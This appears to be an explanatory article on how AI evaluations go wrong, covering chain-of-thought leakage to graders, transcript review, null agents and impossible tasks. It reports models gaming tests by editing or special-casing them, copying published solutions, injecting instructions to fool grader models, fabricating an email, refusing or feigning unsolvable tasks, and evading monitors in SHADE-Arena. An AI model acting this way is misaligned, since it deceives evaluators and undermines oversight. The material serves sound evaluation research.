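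A better test adds an explicit admission, such as a plan to fake the results, to the chain of thought in an episode with an honest answer. If the reward drops, the grader is penalizing the admission. Swapping one bland chain of thought for another would miss a grader that reacts only to confessions.

This check can find leaks that someone reading the grader's input would overlook, such as a score that an earlier program computed from the reasoning. But it can miss a grader that receives the chain of thought and happens to ignore it in the episodes tested. Reading the input would catch that fault before a change to the grader's instructions led it to use the reasoning. Teams also need other tests, because a grader that never sees the reasoning can still accept wrong answers.

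Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger error when it arose in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch such environments fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, made without knowledge of Anthropic's code, and the second excludes maintaining the process. The checks would be expensive compared with training a frontier model only if these estimates were far too low.

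### Did the leaks damage the released models?

Anthropic does not know whether the error affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets, but considers it plausible. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% to 3.8%. The leak could have caused the increase, but Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors, and the result cannot separate the two explanations.

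Anthropic also replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model solved them just as well. This is good evidence that the model does not hide a code in its wording, at least in mathematics. It does not show whether the model leaves things out, as happened in Google's run. Anthropic concluded that its errors, which included others in monitoring and security, posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

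OpenAI first checked whether seeing the chain of thought had changed the graders' scores. A grader that saw it and one that didn't agreed about as often as two graders that didn't see it and had slightly different prompts. Any effect was therefore too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording a prompt.

OpenAI then measured monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. It used a score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, and has a suite of 13 monitorability evaluations covering 24 environments. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that the score was unaffected. The rerun is stronger evidence than watching the score over time, because other parts of training could raise the score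 while the leak lowered it.

Redwood Research, which saw a draft of OpenAI's analysis and discussed it with the company, mostly agreed that the damage was unlikely to be substantial. It said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. It is still concerned about effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's tests to detect.

The grader might ignore the reasoning nearly all the time but occasionally change its score because of it. If two graders without access to the reasoning already disagree on 3% of episodes because of their prompts, a further 1% of disagreement would be hard to see. Redwood asked for a more sensitive measure, the average difference between scores given with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training. That would show how much of the training signal could have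 come from the model's chain of thought.

In Redwood's more worrying example, a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes. Suppose the grader lowers the reward only in those episodes. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the monitorability score would stay the same. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, these episodes would make up 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of the total, or 15 in a million.

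Redwood's review gives this product as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times the correct figure of 1.5 in 100,000. The error matters a little because Redwood argues that even this fraction of OpenAI's training might exceed the amount used in almost any study of how quickly such pressure damages monitorability. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, which Redwood offers only as a possibility, the correct fraction would still be 150 million tokens. It is unknown whether that is enough to stop a model from mentioning one subject.

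OpenAI's staff told Redwood they considered the example unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough transcripts to know that the models did not express such wishes. OpenAI also ran experiments in which training on the chain of thought did not change various properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than the training of any released model had. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, but rare admissions of bad motives might disappear faster than a confident tone develops.

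Redwood put the chance that the leak had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similar goals at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, Redwood expected that the reasoning would usually still reveal a harmful action as the model carried it out, though it might not reveal the model's bad goals earlier. Redwood also noted that OpenAI's case depends partly on trust. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but the evidence would not persuade someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting only favourable results.

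Some of the pressure on the chain of thought comes from sources other than these bugs. Rewarding a model's visible answers can also change how it reasons, and Redwood Research thinks this may well have mattered more than OpenAI's small leak. Developers also train new models on text from older ones. Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models in the early training of Mythos Preview, and those models had learned from even older ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A model trained with correct reward code could therefore inherit habits from a predecessor whose grader read reasoning it was meant to ignore.

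## What does reading transcripts show that a score does not?

A score gives only the share of attempts that passed. Someone who reads the transcripts can often work out why an attempt passed or failed.

Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, measured a nine-point gain for a new model on a data-analysis test and planned to pass the result to the company's research team, but read the transcripts first. They showed that the new model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database query returns, and so happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. After Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

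The story comes from *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, Arize's write-up of a talk Buleandra gave at an Arize event. Arize sells software for inspecting transcripts, and its write-up omits what the defect was and how many of the nine points remained after the fix. But this is one of the few documented cases in which someone caught such an error before anyone acted on the number. Rerunning the test would probably not have exposed the error, because the model's habit would have produced a similar gain each time.

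### Choosing what to read

A single transcript can exceed 10,000 words, and an evaluation can produce thousands of them. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises reading some by hand, including passes as well as failures, before automating anything. Some kinds of attempt are more likely than others to expose a fault.

| What to read | What may be wrong |
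|---|---|
| Tasks that no model solves | The task is broken or the grader is too strict |
| Tasks on which stronger models do worse | The answer key is wrong |
| Passes that took very few steps | The model found a shortcut |
| Attempts that ran out of tokens or steps | A tool is faulty or the task is badly designed |
| Attempts with tool errors | The environment lacks software the task needs |

Stronger models should do better on a sound task. But if the answer key breaks the rules the agent has to follow, a careless model may pass where a careful one fails.

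The reader then turns what they noticed into a rubric, a written procedure for classifying the remaining transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues wrote one for failed attempts at customer-service tasks. The reader first checks whether the agent broke the written policy or ignored what the customer wanted. If so, the failure counts as the agent's. If not, the reader looks for an answer key that conflicts with the policy or the database, or for instructions with more than one reasonable meaning. The task counts as faulty only if one of these problems best explains the failure.

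A program or a language model can apply the rubric to the rest of the transcripts. Dubois and colleagues first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" to find out how often models had refused cybersecurity tasks. This found only a few cases because models refused in many ways. A language model with a four-category rubric did much better, agreeing with a researcher's labels 99% of the time.

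The researchers then noticed that some models avoided a task by claiming it was unsolvable. They added this behavior to the rubric and compared the grading model's labels with the same hand-labelled transcripts again. This second comparison is weaker evidence because those transcripts had helped shape the rubric. It is safer to check the final version on transcripts that weren't used to write it, including some that the grading model did not flag, since only those can show what it missed.

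### Attempts that never began

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its private cybersecurity tasks. Nine models from two developers had each attempted all 71 tasks ten times. In each task, an agent has to find a secret string, called a flag, by breaking into a system or analysing files.

The staff first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks and noticed that a model they call B4 kept refusing, which the score counted as ordinary failure. They then measured the length of every transcript and found that about 30% of B4's ran to roughly 800 messages. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent the apology through the tool for submitting flags, so the harness returned a message that the flag was incorrect and let the model continue. B4 used that tool 60,000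 times in 710 attempts.

If the refusals were spread evenly over easy and hard tasks, B4's success rate on the attempts it made would be 1/0.7, or 1.43, times its recorded rate. The refusals may not have been spread evenly, and UK AISI could not say whether the model would have solved more tasks if it had tried. In a safety test, this kind of error makes a model look less dangerous than it may be, because a model that declines to hack gets the same score as one that cannot, and someone may later find a prompt that gets around the refusals.

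The review also found problems that the scores did not show. Three models tended to give up partway through a task, asking the user for help or writing long farewells instead of using their tools. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although UK AISI had set it to "high". All nine models were already public when UK AISI published these findings.

Refusals can also make a score look better. In October 2023, Anthropic described a model that appeared perfectly unbiased on a test of social bias because it was not answering the questions.

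### CORE-Bench: two changes behind one jump

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. In late 2025 its developers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%, lower than the 51% scored by an older model, Opus 4.1. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then looked into the result. About a week after publishing the original score, the developers confirmed his findings and raised the score to 95%, as they explain in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

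Carlini both changed the scaffold and found mistakes in the grading. Readers can use the percentages on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard to work out how many tasks each change added.

| Scaffold | Grading | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, built by the benchmark's developers | Automatic | 42% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Automatic | 78% | 35 of 45 |
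| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95% | 42 of 44 |

About two thirds of the increase therefore came from the scaffold, and one third from the grading. But the developers corrected the grades only for the Claude Code run, so it is unclear how much the same corrections would have added to the original 42%.

The effect of the scaffold also depended on the model. Switching to Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4's from 33% to 47%, but lowered Opus 4.1's from 51% to 42%. The developers are not sure why, but they suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions help weaker models and hinder stronger ones.

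The grading mistakes are easier to explain. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. The usual formula for such an interval is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their results and t is about 4.3 for three runs. If the code gives exactly the same result every time, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number. An agent that rounds the result then fails, which is why the grader rejected "96.12".

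Other tasks had vague instructions, and the grader rejected answers based on reasonable interpretations of them. The strict intervals and vague instructions together affected eight tasks, and the developers marked Opus 4.5's answer correct on all eight. They removed a ninth task because it needed a dataset that was no longer online.

These faults had been hard to notice when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. The developers concluded that automatic grading had worked for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark and that people had to check the rest.

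Regrading failures can only raise a score, so a fair correction also requires rereading the passes, and it should cover every model in the comparison. The leaderboard gives a hand-corrected score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, so the gap between its 95% and Sonnet 4.5's 62% may be overstated.

### τ-bench Airline: half the tasks were faulty

Kirgis and colleagues found a larger problem in the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's policy. They examined attempts by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

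The study reports a measure called pass^5, the probability that a model succeeds on all of five independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. It matters for customer service because an airline needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. A model that succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task has a pass^5 of only 0.9⁵, or 59%. If a model made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimate for that task is

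C(c, 5) / C(n, 5),

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of five that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten attempts, it is 126/252, or 50%.

The researchers began with tasks that all the models together solved less than 5% of the time, and tasks on which more capable models did relatively badly. They used what they saw to write the rubric, had two language models apply it, and then checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy prohibited. Eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as a tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin that changed the price but not the cabin.

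Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. Those tasks made up half the benchmark, so their average must have been about 1.6%. Models almost never passed them five times in a row, so even a perfect agent would have struggled to score much above 50%.

This analysis risks circular reasoning because the researchers looked for faults among tasks that models fail. Removing any such task raises the average, even if the task is sound and merely difficult. An earlier, independent review of the same tasks by a team at Amazon reduces this worry. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that review only after finishing their own analysis, and the two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, whereas chance would produce agreement on about 25. Removing these tasks also does not fix false passes, such as those that a null agent earned on other tasks in the benchmark.

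The transcripts also revealed differences in behaviour between models that an airline would miss if it chose by score alone. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

### Passes that did not solve the task

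The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old evaluation transcripts for cheating. In Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges from past competitions, GPT-5 passed three times and o3 once by finding published solutions on the internet. In SWE-bench Verified, o3 passed two of 498 tasks after looking up newer versions of the software that already contained the fix. o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests but would clearly not have fixed the problem, in one case by disabling the failing check.

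The loopholes in CVE-Bench affected more models. Its tasks ask an agent to attack a server through a specific known vulnerability, but the grader checks only whether the attack had the intended effect, such as taking the server offline. GPT-4o took a server offline by sending it endless random data until it stopped responding. CAISI found that five models had passed at least one of the 15 tasks without using the specified vulnerability.

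On most benchmarks these false passes were too rare to change a score much. O4-mini's run had five in 498, or 1%. Their rarity also makes them hard to find by reading at random. Someone who read 20 random transcripts from that run would have had only an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the five.

CAISI therefore had models read the transcripts first. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three reviewer models receive the transcript, the original grade, the intended solution and a rubric with examples of what does and does not count as cheating. Each model rates its confidence in every finding from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages. CAISI kept findings with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating. People did not read everything the models did not flag, so the counts may be too low.

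Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. CAISI searched Cybench transcripts for guessing and found that every model it checked had tried to guess a flag on at least one task. None of the guesses worked. Some agents edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which made no difference because the harness restores them before grading. A score does not show these failed attempts, but they suggest what a model might do if a future harness had a weakness.

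CAISI has since cut off internet access in its coding evaluations and limited it to approved sites in its cybersecurity evaluations, apart from installing software. It also found that some of its instructions had been unclear. For instance, it had never told agents on Cybench not to look up solutions.

### How reliable are model readers?

Using models to check transcripts adds another grader that can be wrong. The τ-bench study offers a way to measure this, because Kirgis and colleagues checked two model readers and the Amazon team against their own list of 25 faulty tasks.

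| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | On the list of 25 | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |

The models missed few faults but raised many false alarms. Deleting every task GPT-5 flagged would have removed 12 that the researchers judged to be sound. The models are therefore useful for deciding what a person should read, but not for making the final decision. The comparison may also overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers checked the tasks by hand after the models had flagged them, and the flags could have influenced the researchers' judgments.

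False alarms are a smaller problem than missed cases if a person checks every alarm. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers, which might, for example, report every internet search, and narrowing the rubric later. CAISI's reviewer models were much more reliable when they had the intended solution. Without it, they often labeled legitimate ways of finding a flag as cheating.

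Model readers also make mistakes because a transcript leaves things out. *Trace2Skill* (2026) compared two model readers that explained 33 failed attempts. One had only the log, while the other could also open the agent's files, compare its answer with the correct one and test possible fixes. They strongly agreed on the cause in only four cases. When a log contained a parse error (a message that the software could not interpret some text), the log-only reader named it as the main cause 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the other reader. In one case, the log-only reader invented three causes for a failure when the output was correct.

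An agent may report that it has changed a booking when the database is still the same. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) acknowledges that its transcript-based method cannot detect this if the transcript doesn't show whether the database changed. A person reading the transcript has the same limitation and would have to check the database itself. Saving the final state of the environment with each transcript would make this check possible.

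Sometimes a transcript contains evidence of a problem that the rubric has no category for. Who&When is a public collection of failed runs by teams of agents, with human labels for the agent and step responsible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 45% of the failures in the hand-crafted part of Who&When ended when a model provider's content filter crashed the run. The harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. Because every label has to name an agent, the labels cannot describe this kind of failure, but a simple text search found it. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving models that read transcripts an "other" category so that they can report problems nobody has thought of.

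Even with these weaknesses, transcripts can help an auditor who would otherwise read only the task and its grading code. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) cites a test of an automated auditing tool, BenchGuard, on the benchmark ScienceAgentBench. Adding full transcripts raised the share of known faults that one model found from 83.3% to 91.7%. Those percentages are consistent with 10 and 11 faults out of 12, so the improvement may be a single fault. The results were inconsistent on another benchmark, where the tool had only transcript summaries.

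### Would better benchmarks make reading unnecessary?

Many of these faults were in the benchmarks, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not remove the need to read transcripts, because nobody can foresee every shortcut or unexpected solution. For example, CORE-Bench's developers checked every paper by hand to avoid impossible tasks, and still missed faults that came to light only with a much stronger agent. In CAISI's review, only o3 and GPT-5 passed Cybench tasks by finding solutions online, even though older models had attempted the same challenges. A benchmark that works well with one generation of models may therefore need to be checked again for the next.

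Reading transcripts can also help build a better benchmark. In *HealthAgentBench*, a set of 75 medical tasks, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe running several frontier agents on each task before accepting it. People and language models then read the transcripts for shortcuts, such as a grading script left where the agent could find it, and for ambiguities that would allow more than one correct answer. A task with either problem goes back for redesign. This catches faults before anyone publishes a score, but only those that the trial agents happen to expose.

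An unexpected solution sometimes deserves credit for its outcome alone. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, that Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. But copying a published solution to a Cybench challenge is weak evidence that a model could break into a system nobody has written about. Evaluators can see what the model did by reading the transcript, but they still have to decide whether it counts as the skill they meant to measure.

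The remaining objection to reading transcripts is cost. UK AISI paid about £30 to have GPT-4.1 check 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 would cost about £2,100 per question. The actual cost would probably be lower, because the 90 were failed attempts that had used their whole token budget. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading is usually cheaper than running more attempts, because a reader model processes a transcript only a few times, while an agent processes its growing history at every step. More attempts also would not have revealed that B4 was refusing.

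These figures leave out the time people spend reading, writing rubrics and checking labels, which is harder to reduce. UK AISI only spot-checked its model reader's labels and said that a statistical check would have been better. It also found that the reader was more reliable when given one message at a time than when given a whole transcript. A single message is enough to identify an explicit refusal, but identifying a shortcut may require comparing the first message with the last.

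## What do tasks with a known result reveal?

Someone who reads transcripts has to recognise faults unaided. A known-answer task makes faults easier to recognise because the evaluators know the correct score in advance, and any other score means something is wrong. Four kinds of control work this way.

| Control | Correct result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Passes | The task is broken, or the grader rejects good work |
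| Null agent | Scores at the floor | The grader accepts missing work |
| Random guessing | Scores at chance | The code misreads answers or leaks them |
| Impossible task | Nobody passes honestly | The task is not really impossible, or a model tricked the grader |

### Reference solutions

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task and running it through all the graders. If it passes, the task is solvable and the graders accept at least one correct answer. If it fails, an agent's failure on the same task can't be blamed on the agent until somebody finds out why the reference solution failed. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues drew up after studying 17 benchmarks, likewise recommends a program that solves each task automatically.

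Some benchmarks include reference solutions. Each SWE-bench task, for example, has the patch that originally fixed the bug. LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, has no reference solutions, so its users have to write their own to run this check.

A reference solution is worth rerunning because a task can break after its release. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks stopped working when the websites they used changed. According to Zhu and colleagues, this made one leading agent's score on those tasks 28 percentage points too low. A reference solution for each task would have started failing too. Moving a benchmark to new machines can also break tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built a new test from SWE-bench and dropped every task whose original patch failed in their own environment.

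Preparing this check can reveal faults of the opposite kind. During trial runs of the cybersecurity benchmark CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed one type of attack. The agents were supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the grader only checked whether anything had contacted it. The server was on the agents' own network, so they could connect to it directly. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%. The team says it made this correction while the benchmark was still in development.

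The main weakness of a reference solution is that it can pass even when the tests reject every other valid solution. BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, compares the result of the agent's query with that of a stored query. One task asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns only one. BIRD will pass whichever query it has stored and fail the other. Some SWE-bench tests are also too strict, even though the original patches pass them.

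On a benchmark like BIRD, the stored query would pass even if it were wrong, because the grader compares it with itself. Zhu and colleagues cite a review of about 500 BIRD tasks in which 11.65% of the stored queries were incorrect. The check is more informative when the tests do not come from the reference solution, or when a second person solves the task without seeing the first solution.

### Null agents

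Zhu and colleagues ran a null agent, which does nothing, on τ-bench. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for a GPT-4o agent, and 6% of the retail tasks. The τ-bench grader compares the final database with the expected one and, on some tasks, checks the agent's replies for certain text. The null agent therefore passes any task where the right response is to refuse and no text is required.

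The researchers then tried an agent that printed all the data it could reach. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. A few tasks require only a short piece of text, sometimes just "4", which a large enough dump of data contains.

A null agent, which does nothing, also gets the same result on every run. If it passes 38% of tasks once, it passes the same 38% five times in a row, so its pass^5 is also 38%. The models that Kirgis and colleagues examined had an average pass^5 of only 20.8%, although the faulty tasks lowered their scores.

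Real agents may still have done the work on the tasks they passed. An agent that looked up the booking, read the policy and politely refused would leave the database in the same state as one that did nothing, so the grader cannot distinguish them. A better grader could also require the agent to look up the booking and give the customer the right reason for the refusal.

A null agent's score of 0% is little evidence that the grader accepts correct work. On BIRD, a null agent scored 0%, as it should, even though some of the stored queries were incorrect. The checklist therefore lists a trivial agent's score alongside other evidence that developers should publish. Publishing that score would also have drawn attention to a flaw in WebArena, where a model used as a grader accepted empty replies on some tasks.

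### SWE-Lancer: a perfect score with no work done

SWE-Lancer tests whether agents can do freelance programming jobs. Its tests were in a password-protected ZIP file on the same machine as the agent. The agent couldn't read the tests without the password, but it could list the file names and overwrite the files. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that replaced the tests with a statement that is always true, such as one equals one. It scored 100% without completing any of the jobs.

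A null agent would probably have missed this fault, because the original tests would have failed on unchanged code. The experiment shows that an agent could get a perfect score this way, but not that any model with a published score had done so. Restoring the original tests before grading, as the SWE-bench Verified harness does, would close this particular loophole.

Zhu and colleagues do not report a fix for either τ-bench or SWE-Lancer. Both faults were found after the benchmarks were public. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, the team's summary for general readers, lists both faults among the problems with benchmarks that developers use to evaluate frontier agents.

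### Random guessing

On a test with k options per question, a program that picks at random should get a proportion c = 1/k right. Its score will vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of

√(c(1−c)/N),

where N is the number of questions. With four options and 400 questions, the expected score is 25% and the standard deviation is about 2.2 points, so roughly 95% of runs should fall between 21% and 29%.

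A score outside that range can point to the bug. Suppose the program numbers the options from 0 to 3 while the answer key numbers them from 1 to 4. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the options, a quarter of the questions have a key of 4, which no guess can match, and the score drops to about 19%. A score of zero suggests that the code cannot read any of the answers, perhaps because it compares "B" with "(B)".

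Random guessing cannot reveal a scrambled answer key, because random answers match a wrong key as often as a right one. It also cannot show that C is the correct answer too often. A program that always answers C would detect this, because it would score 40% if C were the correct answer to 40% of the questions.

On open-ended tasks guessing should almost never succeed, and the checklist advises benchmark developers to require answers that are complex enough to ensure this.

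### Constant answers that won chat comparisons

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a more elaborate null agent that submitted the same text in reply to every question. It beat the best chatbots on three popular benchmarks graded by GPT-4.

| Benchmark | Fixed text | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
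| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers first tried replies that contained self-praise or a request for a high score, and these won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. Testing this benchmark with an ordinary null agent would therefore have revealed no problem.

The winning text imitated the layout of the grader's own instructions. It included an instruction to ignore the replies above, followed by a fake question, "Output nothing", and two empty replies. GPT-4 tended to choose the first of the two identical replies, which the text labelled as its own. This alone won 76.8% of the AlpacaEval comparisons after the adjustment for length. The researchers raised the figure to 86.5% by adding a string of gibberish they had found by trial and error on a different set of questions.

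Zheng and colleagues called for defences against such cheating, and the next year Zhu and colleagues published a checklist in which they ask developers to make model graders resistant to it. By 2026, a model had tried something similar with text it wrote itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an earlier version of the model that was writing code for a grader model to accept or reject. After several rejections, the earlier version inserted instructions meant to manipulate the grader. Anthropic saw fewer than ten such cases in early internal use and none in the final model, and thought this attempt very unlikely to fool most language models.

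### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

ImpossibleBench takes programming tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and changes their tests to contradict the written task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, a test that should expect 4 might expect 5. In the "conflicting" version, one test expects 4 and another expects 5 for the same input. The instructions tell the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests are wrong. A model that follows these instructions should score 0%.

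Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 make the changes, and some of them did not work. To find these, the researchers ran the original patch and an empty patch on every altered SWE-bench task. Both should have failed, but at least one passed on 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The researchers removed those tasks before testing any models, so the known-answer tests caught the errors before anyone had published a score. They could not do the same for LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions, so a few of the passes there may not involve cheating.

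GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%. Models cheated far less on the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off version.

Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or code that counted the test's calls to a function so that it could return two different answers for the same input. A few returned an object that compared as equal to anything. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

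Anthropic has run its own impossible coding tasks since at least 2025. The Claude 4 system card shows one in which the model must write a function to calculate integrals. Three of the four tests are correct, but the other has an expected value of 0.152621 when the right answer is about 0.8427. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a correct function, could not pass the faulty test, and added code that returned the expected number for all four tests. When the user asked it to report incorrect tests instead, it still added a special case for the faulty one. Given the same request, Claude Opus 4 left its function alone and explained the mistake in the test.

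The 2026 system cards give hack rates for newer models. A model classifies each attempt as a hack or not, so these rates depend on an additional grader, whereas ImpossibleBench only counts passes. The older figures below come from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card, and the later ones come from the Opus 4.7 card, as copied in the blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*.

| Model | Opus 4.6 card: plain prompt | Opus 4.6 card: told not to hack | Opus 4.7 card: plain prompt | Opus 4.7 card: told not to hack |
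|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% | – | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% | – | – |
| Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% | 45% | 25% |
| Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% | 45% | 37.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | 40% | 27.5% |
| Mythos Preview | – | – | 37.5% | 20% |
| Opus 4.7 | – | – | 45% | 12.5% |

The two cards give different rates for the same models. Opus 4.6's rate with the instruction not to hack rose from 23% in the first card to 37.5% in the second. Anthropic may have changed the test, but chance could also explain the difference. Allowing for rounding, every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which is what 40 attempts per model would produce. If there were only 40, the 95% margin of error around 37.5% would be about 15 points, and most of the differences between models would be too small to distinguish from chance.

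These figures can also have bugs. In September 2025, Anthropic corrected the impossible-task results in the Claude 4 system card, when the models were already in use.

Impossible tasks can also reveal problems outside programming. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to forward an email that was not in the inbox, and the model sometimes wrote the missing email itself and sent it. According to *Reward Hacking*, which summarises the Mythos Preview card, Opus 4.6 hacked 24.0% of impossible tasks of this kind with a neutral prompt and 31.6% when told not to hack.

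### Is the grader at fault, or the model?

A model can pass an impossible task dishonestly only if the grader has a weakness and the model exploits it. Grading the original solution and an empty one helps separate these two conditions, because neither solution is designed to cheat. If either passes, the task or the grader is faulty. If both fail and the model passes, the model has very probably exploited the grader, and its transcript should show how.

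Evaluators can then keep the grader the same and change the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under the strictest one. Since the tests were the same, the difference came from how the model responded to its instructions. The strictest prompt had less effect on o3, which still passed 33%. A pass under the loosest prompt is weaker evidence of cheating, because that prompt told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, and it could not do both.

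Researchers can also keep the model the same and change what it can access. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and prevented edits to the tests, but the models could still write special cases.

Another option was to let the model report a faulty task and stop. This reduced GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

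Because most ordinary tasks can be solved honestly, a high pass rate on impossible tasks does not mean that a model's ordinary scores are inflated by the same amount. Evaluators also can't assume that the next model will behave like the last. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models exploit graders more often. More capable models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench, but Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

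### Canary tasks in a live run

The controls described so far mostly test an evaluation before it starts. A canary task is a known-answer task that runs alongside the real ones and warns the team if something breaks during the evaluation. A canary string, despite the similar name, is a unique marker that benchmark developers put in their files so that others can find or remove copies in training data. It can reveal that a model may have seen the questions, but it can't detect a grader failure.

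Suppose a fault affects 10% of tasks and a run includes 20 canaries. As with sampling transcripts, the chance that the fault reaches at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%.

Raising this chance to 95% would take 29 canaries, assuming that the canaries resemble the other tasks. If the fault affects only tasks that need a certain software library, and no canary uses that library, the chance is zero however many canaries there are. Canaries should therefore use the same tools as the real tasks and run on the same machines, at different times during the evaluation.

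A canary can reveal a fault only if the fault changes its result. If the grader starts accepting everything, a canary that should pass will still pass, so the team also needs canaries that should fail, such as an empty answer.

If a model has to solve the canaries, it may occasionally fail for ordinary reasons. If it passes each of 20 canaries 99% of the time, 18% of healthy runs will include at least one failure. Waiting for two failures before investigating cuts false alarms to about 2% of healthy runs, but the 10% fault has only a 61% chance of affecting two or more canaries. Replaying stored reference solutions and empty answers avoids this trade-off when the grader is an ordinary program, because their results should never vary. Replaying does not test the connection to the model, so a few easy tasks for the model are still useful.

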